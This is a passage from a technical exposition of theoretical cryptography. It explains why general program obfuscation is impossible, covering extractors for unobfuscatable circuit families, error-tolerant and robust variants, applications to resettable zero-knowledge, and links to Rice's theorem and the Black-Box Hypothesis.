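- B_{K,α,β}(c_1, …, c_k) = α if Dec_K(c_i) = β_i for every i, and k zeros otherwise.

E returns encryptions of the bits of α. Hom takes two ciphertexts and an operation on two bits, and returns an encryption of the result. The caller specifies one of the 16 possible operations with a four-bit table. These include AND, OR, XOR, NOT (which ignores the second bit) and two constant operations (which ignore both). Only B returns anything unencrypted, and only when given encryptions of the bits of β.

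These inputs are all short. For k = 128, a ciphertext has 129 bits, so a query to Hom takes 2 × 129 + 4 = 262 bits and a query to B takes 128 × 129 = 16,512 bits. D's input stays at about 16,500 bits no matter how large the evaluated circuit is.

Hom is short for homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, points out that this is trivial for anyone who has the key, since they can decrypt the data, compute on it and encrypt the result. Doing it without the key is difficult, and Craig Gentry found the first plausibly secure scheme for that in 2009. Hom contains the key K, so the trivial version is enough, and the proof could use it eight years before Gentry's scheme.

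Barak also explains why computing on encrypted data doesn't by itself provide obfuscation. Someone who evaluates an encrypted program gets an encrypted answer, but a user of obfuscated software needs the actual answer. An obfuscator therefore has to release some information and withhold the rest. In D, B does this by releasing α only to someone who has computed an encryption of β.

### A worked extraction

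Let k = 2, α = 10 and β = 01. This k is far too small to be secure, but it is enough to show the steps. C returns 01 on input 10 and 00 on the other three inputs. Its first output bit is always 0, and its second is 1 only when the input bits are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. One implementation computes the second bit as x1 AND (NOT x2), and another as x1 XOR (x1 AND x2). Both use a single constant gate for the first bit.

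Suppose f_K returns 1, 0, 1 and 1 for r = 00, 01, 10 and 11. The extractor isn't given these values. It queries E for both bits of α and receives (01, 1) and (11, 1). The masks are 0 and 1, so the bits of α are 1 and 0, although both ciphertexts end in 1.

The extractor now goes through the gate list and sends Hom one query per gate, with ciphertexts in place of bits. The table shows Hom's answers and the bits hidden from the extractor.

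| Query | x1 AND (NOT x2) | x1 XOR (x1 AND x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hom, constant gate | (01, 0), hides 0 | (01, 0), hides 0 |
| Hom, inner gate | NOT: (00, 0), hides 1 | AND: (10, 1), hides 0 |
| Hom, outer gate | AND: (10, 0), hides 1 | XOR: (11, 0), hides 1 |
| B, on the two output bits | (01, 0) and (10, 0) hide 01; B returns 10 | (01, 0) and (11, 0) hide 01; B returns 10 |

The inner gate values and the final ciphertexts differ. But both circuits compute C, so both sets of output ciphertexts decrypt to β, and B returns α = 10.

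Each extraction takes two queries to E, three to Hom and one to B. In general, the extractor makes k queries to E, one to Hom for every gate, and one to B. For a scrambled circuit of a million gates and k = 128, that makes 1,000,129 queries. For each query, the extractor runs the part of the scrambled code that computes D, which may have about a million gates. The total is about 10^12 gate evaluations, or about 17 minutes at a billion per second. Extraction therefore takes time roughly quadratic in the size of the scrambled circuit.

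The extractor needs only a circuit that maps α to β, even if that circuit doesn't compute C. In the example, a circuit that swaps its two input bits also works, and so does one that always outputs 01. A querier can write such circuits too. With k = 2, evaluating all four constant circuits always reveals α, but with k = 128 there are 2^128 of them, and trying one amounts to guessing β.

### Why queries do not reveal α

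A querier can use E and Hom as the extractor does, so they can evaluate any circuit they know on the encrypted α. But they don't know a circuit that maps α to β. Querying C doesn't give them one, because C accepts only plain strings and returns only its final output. The extractor has C's gates, so it can apply each of them to ciphertexts through Hom.

The proof must also rule out every other way of getting α from D. Barak and colleagues first treat D as if its encryptions used true randomness. They then change D's answers in stages until none depends on α, and show that no efficient querier S would behave noticeably differently after any change.

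The proof begins with B. Any k ciphertexts that S submits decrypt to a single k-bit string. Because β is random and no other part of D depends on it, each query matches β with probability 2^−k as long as no earlier query has matched. If S makes q queries to B, the chance that any of them matches is at most q/2^k. The proof can therefore replace B with a function that always returns zeros.

Next, the proof replaces every answer from Hom with an encryption of 0, whatever the operation. If S makes q queries to Hom, there are q + 1 versions of the experiment, numbered from 0 to q. In version i, the first i answers are genuine and the rest are encryptions of 0, so version q is the original. If S behaved noticeably differently in versions 0 and q, it would also do so in some pair of neighbouring versions. For example, if q is 1,000 and the probability that S outputs 1 is one percentage point higher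 in version 1,000 than in version 0, then this probability differs by at least 0.001 percentage points between some pair of neighbours.

Versions i and i + 1 differ only in answer number i + 1, and only if the genuine answer is an encryption of 1. If S behaved differently in the two versions, an attacker could use S to help distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which CCA1 security rules out. The attacker runs S and answers each of its first i queries by having the two ciphertexts decrypted, applying the operation, and having the result encrypted. The attacker then requests the challenge, an encryption of 0 or 1, and gives it to S as answer number i + 1. All later answers are encryptions of 0, so the attacker needs no decryptions after receiving the challenge.

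This argument depends on putting the genuine answers first. If they came after the zeros, the attacker would need decryptions after receiving the challenge, possibly of the challenge itself, and CCA1 security gives no guarantee in that case.

By a similar argument, we can replace the encryptions of α's bits with encryptions of 0, one answer at a time. S then receives only encryptions of 0 from E and Hom, and zeros from B. None of this depends on α, so S outputs α with probability 2^−k. Each change affected the probability only negligibly, so S has only a negligible chance of outputting α with the original D.

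For the pair of programs in the Turing machine proof, the bound q/2^k held however much the querier computed between queries, but the new D is secure only against efficient queriers. Hom's constant operations supply encryptions of known bits, and about 200 of them would normally be enough to determine a 128-bit key. A querier who could try all 2^128 keys would find K and decrypt α. The proof therefore needs a function that looks random to every efficient algorithm, and it uses one-way functions to construct one.

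### Coin tosses in a circuit without randomness

Encryption requires random strings, but an ordinary circuit always returns the same output for the same input. Building one fixed string r into D would not be secure, because every ciphertext would then have the same mask. A querier could get an encryption of 0 from Hom and compare its last bit with the last bit of E's answer for position i. If the bits matched, α_i would be 0; otherwise it would be 1.

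Barak and colleagues instead give D a second key, K′, and have it take its coin tosses on input x from another pseudorandom function, f_{K′}(x). The same query then always gets the same ciphertext, so repeating it reveals nothing new. Across different inputs, a querier without K′ can't efficiently tell these strings from real coin tosses. The proof that D hides α therefore also applies to the deterministic circuit.

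### From the lemma to the full family

With the new D, the argument against obfuscation works for circuits too. Someone has an implementation of either F = C # D or G = Z # D, where Z always returns zeros, and wants to know which. They fix the selector to split it into F_0 and F_1, evaluate F_0 gate by gate with the help of F_1, and obtain a candidate for α. Then they run F_0 on this candidate. The result is always zeros if the original was G, and β if it was F, which is nonzero except with probability 2^−k.

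A querier could tell F from G only by sending α to the first component, and querying C doesn't help them find α, because C returns only zeros until they send it. Suppose a querier S made 1,000 queries to C and had a one percent chance of sending α. An algorithm with access only to D could run S, answer its queries to C with zeros, and output one of those queries at random. It would output α with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. The lemma rules this out, since it shows the probability must be negligible. So if one-way functions exist, no circuit obfuscator meets the virtual black box condition.

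For an unobfuscatable family, the extractor must also rebuild the entire source circuit. Knowing α and β is enough to write out C, but D also contains the keys K and K′. The extractor has run D without learning them. Barak and colleagues therefore add a third component, which returns the source code of D and another random k-bit string, γ, on input α:

C_{α,(D,γ)}(x) = (D, γ) if x = α, and zeros otherwise.

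Sampling from the family means choosing α, β and γ at random, generating D, and outputting C_{α,β} # D # C_{α,(D,γ)}. The third component contains the text of D, but D contains no part of the third component, so their sizes have no circular dependence.

Given any circuit C′ that computes the same function, the algorithm rebuilds the source as follows:

1. It fixes the selector to split C′ into C_1, D′ and C_2, which compute the three components.
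2. It evaluates C_1 gate by gate with queries to D′, and obtains α.
3. It runs C_1 on α, and obtains β.
4. It runs C_2 on α, and obtains the source code of D together with γ.
5. It writes out C_{α,β} # D # C_{α,(D,γ)} in the standard form.

The result is the original circuit, gate for gate, however C′ looked.

The secret is γ. The definition requires the secret to look random even to a querier who receives it and tries to check it, and neither α nor β meets this requirement. A querier can check a candidate for α by sending it to C and seeing whether the answer is nonzero. To check a candidate for β, a querier can use Hom's constant operations to make encryptions of its bits and submit them to B, which returns α if the candidate is right.

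By contrast, γ occurs only in the third component's answer on input α, so a querier who doesn't know α has nothing to compare γ with. Receiving γ doesn't help them find α either, because γ is independent of α, β and D, and they could have picked a random string themselves. They therefore behave almost identically whether they receive γ or an unrelated string, as unlearnability requires. All three conditions hold, so an unobfuscatable family exists if one-way functions do.

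### What holds without the assumption

Barak and colleagues note that private-key encryption with CCA1 security exists if and only if one-way functions exist, so this construction would not be available without them. The impossibility of *efficient* obfuscators still needs no unproved assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

To see this, let C_{α,b} be the circuit that returns the bit b on input α and 0 on every other input. For an efficient obfuscator O, define

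g(α, b, r) = O(C_{α,b}; r),

which is the obfuscated circuit that O produces when its coin tosses are r. Since O is efficient, g is easy to compute. The obfuscated circuit determines b, because it returns 1 at one input if b = 1 and nowhere if b = 0. Anyone who inverted g would find values α′, b′ and r′ that produce the same circuit, and b′ would have to equal b.

But a querier who doesn't know α sees only zeros in both cases, except with negligible probability, and can guess b hardly better than chance. By the virtual black box condition, an efficient algorithm that has the obfuscated circuit can do hardly better than chance either. An efficient algorithm that inverted g one time in a hundred could check each result by recomputing g, toss a coin whenever it had failed, and so guess b correctly about 50.5 percent of the time. This would violate the condition, so no such algorithm exists and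 g is one-way.

If an efficient circuit obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist, and then no circuit obfuscator could exist. This contradiction proves, without any assumption, that efficient circuit obfuscators are impossible. The proof rules out obfuscators with unlimited computing time only if one-way functions exist. The existence of unobfuscatable families also depends on that assumption.

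### What the extractor takes from the code

Barak and colleagues observe that the extractor uses D′ and C_2 only as black boxes, and that only its queries to D′ depend on the gates of C_1. So someone with the gates of C_1 and only query access to D′ and C_2 could recover the complete source of all three.

Even in C_1, the extractor uses the gate list only to look up, for each gate, which two earlier results to combine and which operation to apply. It doesn't need to know what the gate is for or whether it affects the output. As in the Turing machine proof, the extractor receives α from B in answer to a query, so it never has to find α in the code. Confusing code makes reverse-engineering harder for an analyst, who usually tries to work out what a program's parts do. For this extractor, it only means more gates and so more queries.

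Since C_1 is the whole scrambled circuit with its selector fixed, the extractor also evaluates any leftover gates of D and the third component on encrypted bits, even though their results no longer affect the output.

The method works only because the program's designer included E, Hom and B. The exponentiation-based checker for a point function also has a gate list, and anyone can run it, but it comes with no program that evaluates those gates on an encrypted α. So the proof doesn't provide a general technique for reading secrets out of code, and it doesn't settle whether a neural network contains anything comparable to D.

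### Could running the code be enough?

In the proofs for two circuits and for Turing machines, D runs the program it receives and checks the result. Barak and colleagues use relativization, a test from complexity theory, to show that a proof this simple, without encrypted evaluation, cannot work for single circuits.

In this test, obfuscators, adversaries, simulators and the programs themselves can all call some fixed function, known as an oracle, in a single step, and circuits can contain gates that call it. A theorem relativizes if it remains true whatever the oracle is. Proofs that use programs only by running them generally still work with an oracle, because anyone who can call the oracle can also run a program that calls it. The impossibility results for two circuits and for Turing machines relativize.

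The result for single circuits does not, as Barak and colleagues show by describing an oracle that makes efficient obfuscation possible. It works rather like a server that stores programs and runs them on request. Let k here be the length of a circuit's description. The oracle has two functions:

- Registration takes a circuit C and k random bits and returns a random label of 6k bits. No two inputs get the same label.
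- Execution takes a label and an input y. If the label belongs to a circuit C, it returns C(y), and otherwise it returns an error symbol.

To obfuscate C, the owner registers it and publishes a circuit with one gate, which calls the execution function with C's label. Anyone can run this circuit, but its text contains only a random label. Guessing another program's label is very unlikely to succeed, because at most 2^(2k) of the 2^(6k) possible strings are labels, or one in 2^(4k). Barak and colleagues prove that with almost every choice of labels, this obfuscator meets the virtual black box condition. The efficient obfuscator also provides a one-way function, so the theorem fails in this world even though its assumption holds.

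The gate-by-gate extractor fails here because the published circuit has only one gate, which sends the oracle a 6k-bit label and a k-bit input. To evaluate this gate on an encrypted α, Hom would have to decrypt the input, call the oracle and encrypt the answer. But Hom is part of the original circuit, and a circuit with a k-bit description can make oracle calls of at most k bits in total. As in the original problem, the obfuscated code is too large for D, but this time the extractor can't break it into smaller steps.

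If the oracle has one fixed input length and circuits may be larger than that, the problem disappears. The designer adds an operation to Hom that decrypts a full set of input bits, calls the oracle on them and encrypts the answer. The rest of the proof needs almost no change, whatever the oracle computes. Barak and colleagues call this bounded relativization and remark that it matches one interpretation of the idealised setting in which everyone can query a single random function. Under that interpretation, a random function is enough to obfuscate password checkers, as in Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai's scheme, but not every circuit.

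For circuits, therefore, the holder must be able to break the code into steps small enough for D to perform on encrypted bits. Being able to run the code or pass it to another program is not enough. The one-gate circuit is an implementation in the ordinary sense, and its holder can read all of it, but in that world the holder cannot efficiently learn more from it than from queries.

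## Extraction from programs that make errors

The extractors described so far work only on programs that compute the original function exactly. A seller might try to defeat them by giving up some accuracy, since many buyers would accept software that gives one wrong answer in a billion. Whether this works depends on how "almost correct" is defined.

### Two kinds of approximation

Barak and colleagues warn that useless programs can score well on measures such as the share of random inputs on which two programs agree. Their example is a program that checks digital signatures and returns 0 unless the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the checker returns anything else. A program that always returns 0 therefore agrees with the checker on practically every input an outsider could try, even though it rejects every genuine signature.

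They therefore limit the error on each input separately. An obfuscator that tosses coins can produce a different circuit each time it runs. Its output C′ is an ε-approximate implementation of a function f if, for every input x,

Pr( C′(x) = f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the obfuscator's coin tosses. If ε is 0.01, then for any particular input, at most one run in a hundred produces a circuit that gets it wrong. The program that always returns 0 doesn't qualify, because it gets valid signatures wrong in every run.

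A low error rate on every input also guarantees agreement on most inputs. For any distribution of inputs, with probability at least 1 − √ε, an ε-approximate implementation agrees with f on at least a 1 − √ε fraction of inputs. If ε = 0.01, at least 90 percent of runs produce a circuit that is right on at least 90 percent of inputs. The signature checker is a counterexample to the converse.

The family from the previous section no longer works if programs only have to agree on most inputs. In its source circuits, C_{α,β} # D # C_{α,(D,γ)}, the first and third components return zeros everywhere except at α. An obfuscator could replace both with circuits that always return zeros and leave D unchanged. The resulting program would be wrong on at most two inputs. For k = 128, a random input to the first component would reveal the change with a probability of about 3 in 10^39. But the secret γ does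 not appear in the new program, because the designer chose D independently of γ. No extractor could recover γ from it, even with unlimited time, so the family would have to change.

This replacement is always wrong at α, so it is not an ε-approximate implementation for any ε below 1. If the error rate has to be low on every input, the components that return zeros elsewhere can stay, but the extractor still needs repair.

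### Errors aimed at the extractor

The basic extractor splits the scrambled circuit into C_1, D′ and C_2, then sends D′ one query for each gate of C_1, so its queries depend on how C_1 is built. Because the extractor is a fixed algorithm, an obfuscator can run it in advance and exploit this dependence.

In the attack Barak and colleagues describe, the obfuscator randomly picks one of exponentially many circuits for C_{α,β}, say 2^100 of them. It then runs the extractor on the result to see which queries the extractor will send to D′. It chooses a query that would not occur with any of the other circuits, and changes the answer of D′ to that query. Any given input is the altered one for at most one of the 2^100 circuits, so the error rate on each input is at most 2^−100, but the extractor receives a wrong answer whichever circuit was picked.

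Only the queries that depend on the gates of C_1 are vulnerable. The extractor always requests the same k encrypted bits from E and runs C_2 only at α, so the obfuscator can't change these answers without making an error on an input that is the same in every run.

### Hiding the gates from the queries

Barak and colleagues repair the extractor by making its queries to Hom almost independent of the gates. If the extractor could replace the two ciphertexts with fresh random encryptions of the same bits before each query, the query would depend only on the two hidden bits and the operation. There would then be 64 kinds of query, since each bit has two possible values and there are 16 operations.

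For any one kind of query, the ciphertexts are random and unrelated to the program's errors, so the answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The obfuscator could choose the gates so that the extractor makes the kind of query that this program most often gets wrong. But the error rate for the worst kind can't exceed the sum of the error rates for all 64 kinds, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 64ε.

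The extractor doesn't have the key K, so it needs Hom's help to get fresh encryptions. The simplest change, having Hom encrypt the result with a random string r sent by the caller, is insecure because a querier could reuse the r from one of E's ciphertexts and get an encryption of 0 with the same mask. This would reveal the bit of α encrypted in that ciphertext, just as it would if D always used one fixed r.

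The caller must therefore be able to make the coin tosses random without being able to choose them. Barak and colleagues call a function with this property an invoker-randomizable pseudorandom function. It takes the query x and the caller's string r, and must meet two conditions. It must look random to anyone without the key, and for every x, a uniformly random r must give a uniformly random output. They build one as

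f_{K′}(x, r) = p_S(r), where S = g_{K′}(x).

Here g is an ordinary pseudorandom function, and p is a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed function that rearranges the strings of a given length. For a fixed x, the key S is fixed, and p_S sends every r to a different output, so a uniformly random r gives a uniformly random output. But a caller without K′ can't work out which r would repeat an old mask. Both kinds of function exist if one-way functions do.

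The new extractor attaches a fresh random r to each query, so Hom returns a random encryption of the right bit. If all of Hom's answers are correct, the final query to B is a random encryption of β and no longer depends on the gates of C_1. Adding up the chances of error shows that the extractor succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k) for some polynomial p. A family with such an extractor is strongly unobfuscatable, and Barak and colleagues prove that such a family exists if one-way functions exist.

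Because of the polynomial, this kind of extraction tolerates fewer errors as the program gets larger. A scrambled circuit of a million gates requires a million queries to Hom, each of which may fail with probability 64ε. If ε is 10^−10, the extractor fails at most about 0.6 percent of the time, but if ε is one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing. *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) makes the dependence on size explicit by giving the bound as 1 − S·ε, where S is a limit on the circuit's expected size.

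### Programs that are right barely half the time

Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible if the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original on most inputs from some distribution, such as the uniform one. Ruling this out requires functions whose secret can be extracted without relying on the answer at any single input.

A small scheme shows how to spread the information. Let f_K be a pseudorandom function with k-bit inputs and outputs, and replace C_{α,β} with two functions:

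U(x) = f_K(x)

V(x) = f_K(x XOR α) XOR β

For every string r, U(r) XOR V(r XOR α) = β, because the two values of f_K cancel. If r is uniformly random, so is r XOR α. A program that is right on 90 percent of the inputs to U and 90 percent of the inputs to V therefore yields β at least 80 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

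The holder doesn't know α, but can still use the scheme by writing the program P(x) = U′(r) XOR V′(r XOR x), where U′ and V′ are the scrambled code and r is random. P maps α to β at least 80 percent of the time, so the holder can evaluate P's gates on the encrypted α as before.

U and V look like two unrelated random functions to a querier who never queries U at some x and V at x XOR α. A querier who makes 2^40 queries to each function covers 2^80 pairs of inputs, and the chance that the inputs in any pair differ by α is at most 2^−48, or about 4 in 10^15.

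This scheme replaces only C. The function B inside D returns α on one input in 2^k, so B would need a similar replacement. The scheme also fails once a quarter of all answers are wrong, because all the errors can be in V, making half of V's answers wrong. A false value can then appear as often as β.

In *Two papers on Obfuscation, Non-Black-Box Simulation, and Resettable Cryptography* (2013), Bitansky and Paneth report a much stronger theorem. It gives robust unobfuscatable families, whose secrets can be extracted from any program that agrees with the original on slightly more than half of uniformly random inputs. In *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (2015), Canetti, Kalai and Paneth state that the function's key stays completely hidden from a querier, but anyone with code that is correct on a 1/2 + ε fraction of inputs can recover the whole key. Here ε may shrink as k grows, but no faster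 than one over some polynomial in k.

No extractor can recover the key from every program that agrees with a member of the family on at least half of all inputs. Given two members with different keys, a program can compute the first on inputs beginning with 0 and the second on inputs beginning with 1. This program agrees with each member on at least half of all inputs, but an extractor can't return both keys.

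An obfuscator that is correct only on average over its coin tosses still fails to hide the key. Suppose its programs are right 60 percent of the time, averaged over random inputs and coin tosses, so that ε = 0.1. By the calculation of Canetti and colleagues, at least 5 percent of its runs must produce a program that is right on at least 55 percent of inputs. The extractor recovers the key from each of those programs, so it succeeds far more often than the virtual black box condition allows.

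Bitansky and Paneth need a stronger assumption, the existence of trapdoor permutations, when the program may give wrong answers. Canetti and colleagues still state the result under that assumption in 2015. A trapdoor permutation is a one-way function that rearranges its inputs and is easy to invert with an extra piece of information, the trapdoor. RSA is the best-known candidate. One-way functions are enough if the program may return an error symbol on almost every input but must be right whenever it does answer. The extractor can recognize an error symbol and try again, but it can't directly tell a wrong answer from a right one.

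The agreement must be measured on uniformly random inputs. A program could be right on every English sentence of a given length and still be right on less than half of all inputs of that length, because almost all of them are gibberish. This matters for trained neural networks, which approximate their targets on a much narrower range of inputs.

### Proofs that survive a reset

Extraction from imperfect programs is also useful in zero-knowledge protocols, in which a prover convinces a verifier of a fact and reveals nothing else. Some verifiers run on smart cards or virtual machines, which an attacker can reset to an earlier state. The verifier then repeats the same random choices, and the attacker can try different messages against them. A protocol is resettably sound if even a prover that can reset the verifier can't convince it of a false statement.

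Cryptographers show that a protocol is zero-knowledge by constructing a simulator that produces a convincing conversation without being given a proof of the statement. Most early simulators used the verifier as a black box, running and rewinding it. A prover who can reset the verifier can do essentially the same, and so could use such a simulator to prove false statements. A resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol therefore needs a simulator that uses the verifier's code, except for statements that the verifier could efficiently check alone.

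An unobfuscatable family provides exactly this difference between code and queries. The 2012 protocol of Bitansky and Paneth works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier picks a function f_K from the family and commits to the key K.
2. The two parties run a protocol that gives the prover f_K(x) for an input x of the prover's choice and does not tell the verifier what x was.
3. The prover proves that either the statement is true or they know K, without revealing which.

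The honest prover doesn't need f_K and submits zeros. A cheating prover can reset the verifier and collect many values of f_K, but this is only query access, so it can't find K. The simulator has the verifier's code, which it turns into a program for f_K. It then runs the extractor on that program to obtain K and completes the proof without knowing whether the statement is true.

The simulator's program for f_K can make errors because a dishonest verifier may stop halfway. In the actual protocol, the prover encrypts x under a secret key sk. Suppose the encryption is x XOR sk, and the verifier stops whenever it receives all zeros. The program then fails exactly when x = sk. Since the program contains sk and the basic extractor derives its queries from the program's gates, the extractor may query that input. To avoid this, Bitansky and Paneth use a strongly unobfuscatable family and make the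 verifier prove that it knows K, so that K can't depend on sk.

The extractor's quadratic running time causes another problem. If the verifier completes step 2 only once in 10,000 attempts, the simulator must build about 10,000 copies of the verifier into its program to get reliable answers. Extraction then takes about 10^8 units of time. The simulator extracts in only one run in 10,000, but the average extraction time per run is still 10,000 units, and it grows without limit as the verifier completes step 2 less often. Bitansky and Paneth therefore run step 2 twice in a row. If the verifier completes both rounds once in 10,000 attempts, it must complete at least one of them with a probability of at least 1 in 100. A hundred copies are then enough, extraction takes 10^4 units, and the average falls to one.

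This protocol assumes oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender learning which. The oblivious transfer needs to be secure only against parties who follow the rules. Bitansky and Paneth later used their robust families to weaken the assumption to one-way functions.

Bitansky and Paneth also prove a converse, which turns resettably sound protocols into unobfuscatable functions. They start with a protocol in which anyone who convinces the verifier must know a solution to the problem in question, even if they can reset the verifier. They also take a one-way function g. Each function in the new family has a random x, the verifier's coin tosses r and a secret bit b built in, and it does three things:

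- On a special input, it returns y = g(x).
- On the first few messages of a prover who claims to know a preimage of y, it returns the verifier's next message.
- On a complete set of messages, it returns b if the verifier accepts, and an error symbol otherwise.

A querier has the power of a resetting prover. To learn b, they must convince the verifier, which requires knowing a preimage of y, and finding one requires inverting g. Someone with the code can instead turn it into a verifier and run the zero-knowledge simulator on it. The simulator produces messages that the verifier accepts, so the code returns b.

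Most of each function in this family is the honest verifier in a security protocol, and no component is built to evaluate other programs on encrypted data. The secret bit is an artificial addition, but the example shows that having a program's code can give an advantage over querying it, in a setting where cryptographers had a separate reason to want that advantage.

### Ordinary functions and extra information

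The families so far are contrived. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai asked what happens to more natural functions when the adversary knows something besides the obfuscated program. They argue that the adversary normally does. Alice might give her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only those about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so each gives Bob extra information about the other. A useful definition should ensure that Bob learns no more from the two programs than from one of them and query access to the other.

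A filter function returns an answer about x only to a caller who supplies a solution to a puzzle posed by x. For example, a program might sign a document only for callers who can satisfy a logical formula contained in the document. Goldwasser and Kalai show, without any unproved assumption, that many filter functions can't be obfuscated if the adversary has suitable extra information. This holds even when that information is fixed before the function is chosen at random.

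The 2005 paper also considers all families with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Roughly, this means that on some manageable set of inputs, the function's values look to any efficient algorithm as if they contain more randomness than a small circuit could store. All pseudorandom functions belong to this class, as do secure encryption schemes that generate their coin tosses pseudorandomly. When the extra information may depend on the function, the paper shows that either none of these families can be obfuscated, or a simple class of programs that output one bit when given a solution to a public puzzle can't be.

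Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, replace the either-or statement with the assumption that witness encryption exists. Witness encryption encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. Here the puzzle is to find a circuit no larger than the obfuscated program that gives the function's values on the chosen inputs. Anyone who has the program's code has such a circuit, so they can read the message. A querier can collect all the values but can't compress them into a circuit that small.

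If the extra information cannot depend on the function, Bitansky and colleagues need indistinguishability obfuscation for certain pseudorandom functions. The extra information is then an obfuscated program that takes a circuit as input, runs it on the chosen inputs, and returns a pseudorandom function of the results. This program has the same role as D in the argument about two programs. The function can now be an ordinary cipher, but only because the special-purpose program is now in the extra information, which someone has to supply. The theorem doesn't show that the key can be extracted from an ordinary cipher's code without that information.

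### Random oracles and quantum states

The result on bounded relativization showed that a shared random function isn't enough to obfuscate programs that may call it. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai had asked whether it is enough for programs that never call it, if the obfuscator and the obfuscated program can. Canetti and colleagues prove that general obfuscation is impossible here too, if trapdoor permutations exist. Their proof needs robust families because it turns any such obfuscator into one that works without the random function but whose output programs can make errors.

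The new obfuscator imitates the random function by tossing coins. It scrambles the program, runs the result on many random inputs, and lists every query the program makes to the random function, along with the answer. The finished program looks up answers in this list and answers all other queries at random. It can go wrong only if it makes a query that was also made during scrambling but never during the tests. Enough tests make this as rare as the designer likes. The number required is the scrambled program's size times the number of queries made during scrambling, divided by the error rate the designer is willing to add. For a size of 10,000, 1,000 queries and an added error rate of 0.1, this is 100 million tests.

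The list gives an adversary no new information, since anyone with the scrambled program and access to the random function could make such a list. So if the original obfuscator met the virtual black box condition, the new one does too, and its programs are correct on nearly all random inputs. Robust families rule out such an obfuscator. The strongly unobfuscatable family would not have been enough to rule it out, because the new program may always err on particular rare inputs.

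*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) shows that encoding programs in quantum states can't hide all ordinary circuits, even though quantum states can't be copied in general and measurement can disturb them. The result holds if quantum computers can't efficiently solve Learning With Errors, the problem of finding hidden numbers from linear equations with small random errors.

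The earlier extractor runs the scrambled code thousands of times, and a quantum state might not survive even one run. Alagic and colleagues observe that the circuit always gives the same answer to the same input, so the holder can copy the answer and run the computation backwards to recover the state. Running the state on an encrypted α also involves quantum operations, which Hom can't perform. The holder instead uses an encryption scheme that allows quantum computation on encrypted data without the key, so the function no longer needs Hom. The encrypted computation may destroy the state, so the holder does it last, after obtaining from the function a separately obfuscated program that tests whether a ciphertext decrypts to β.

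Ananth and La Placa reached a similar conclusion independently while studying programs that can't be copied. Their adversary recovers the entire program, but they also have to assume that the encryption scheme stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Alagic and colleagues leave open whether quantum states can hide any functions that ordinary obfuscated circuits can't.

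## Deciding properties of a function from its code

Barak and colleagues designed their families to have a secret that can be read from code but not learned from queries, so the families provide little evidence of how common such properties are. In the same paper, they study more generally which yes-or-no facts about a function an efficient algorithm can decide from a circuit but not from queries.

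### Rice's theorem

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call a property of programs semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis, states that no algorithm, however slow, can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

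To see why, suppose some program Q has a property that a program which never stops lacks. (If the never-stopping program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and then runs Q on its own input. If M stops on w, the new program computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, so does the new program, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do in general.

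The theorem applies only to what a program computes, not how it runs. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the contrasting example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which can be decided by running it for seven steps. The theorem also does not rule out determining the properties of particular programs, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. For example, the properties of a program whose only instruction is "return 0" are easy to determine.

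### From programs to circuits

Every semantic property of circuits is decidable, because an algorithm can run a circuit on all 2^n inputs. The question is whether an *efficient* algorithm can decide the property. Borchert and Stephan observed that the obvious analogue of Rice's theorem, that no efficient algorithm decides any non-trivial semantic property of circuits, is false. For example, whether a circuit C returns 0 on the all-zeros input is a semantic property that some circuits have and others don't, and running C once decides it.

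Borchert and Stephan responded by considering only properties that depend on the number of inputs at which a circuit returns 1. Barak and colleagues instead redefined a "trivial" property as one that an efficient querier can decide. For example, a querier can find out with one query whether C returns 0 on the all-zeros input, so having the code is no advantage. They conjectured that every semantic property that an efficient algorithm can decide from circuits is trivial in this sense. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) call this conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*

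More precisely, suppose an efficient algorithm can read any circuit C and give the right answer with probability above 2/3. Under the hypothesis, some efficient algorithm that has query access to C and knows its size can do the same for every C. The exact value 2/3 isn't important, since repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes.

Proving the hypothesis would be very hard because it would also resolve a major open problem by proving that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. One such problem is circuit satisfiability, which asks whether a circuit returns 1 on at least one input. No efficient querier can decide this, because it can't distinguish a point function with a random special input from a function that always returns 0. An efficient algorithm that decided satisfiability from the circuit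 would therefore disprove the hypothesis. So a proof of the hypothesis would show that no such algorithm exists, which implies P ≠ NP.

### A counterexample with a promise

Barak and colleagues disproved a version of the hypothesis for promise problems, in which an algorithm has to answer correctly only on inputs from a stated set.

Their problem comes from the unobfuscatable family. For any circuit that computes the same function as one of the family's source circuits, the answer is "yes" if the source circuit's secret begins with 1 and "no" if it begins with 0. Each function in the family has only one source circuit, so no circuit has both answers, and equivalent circuits have the same answer.

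Someone with a circuit from this set can use the reverse-engineering algorithm A to get the secret, so they can always answer correctly.

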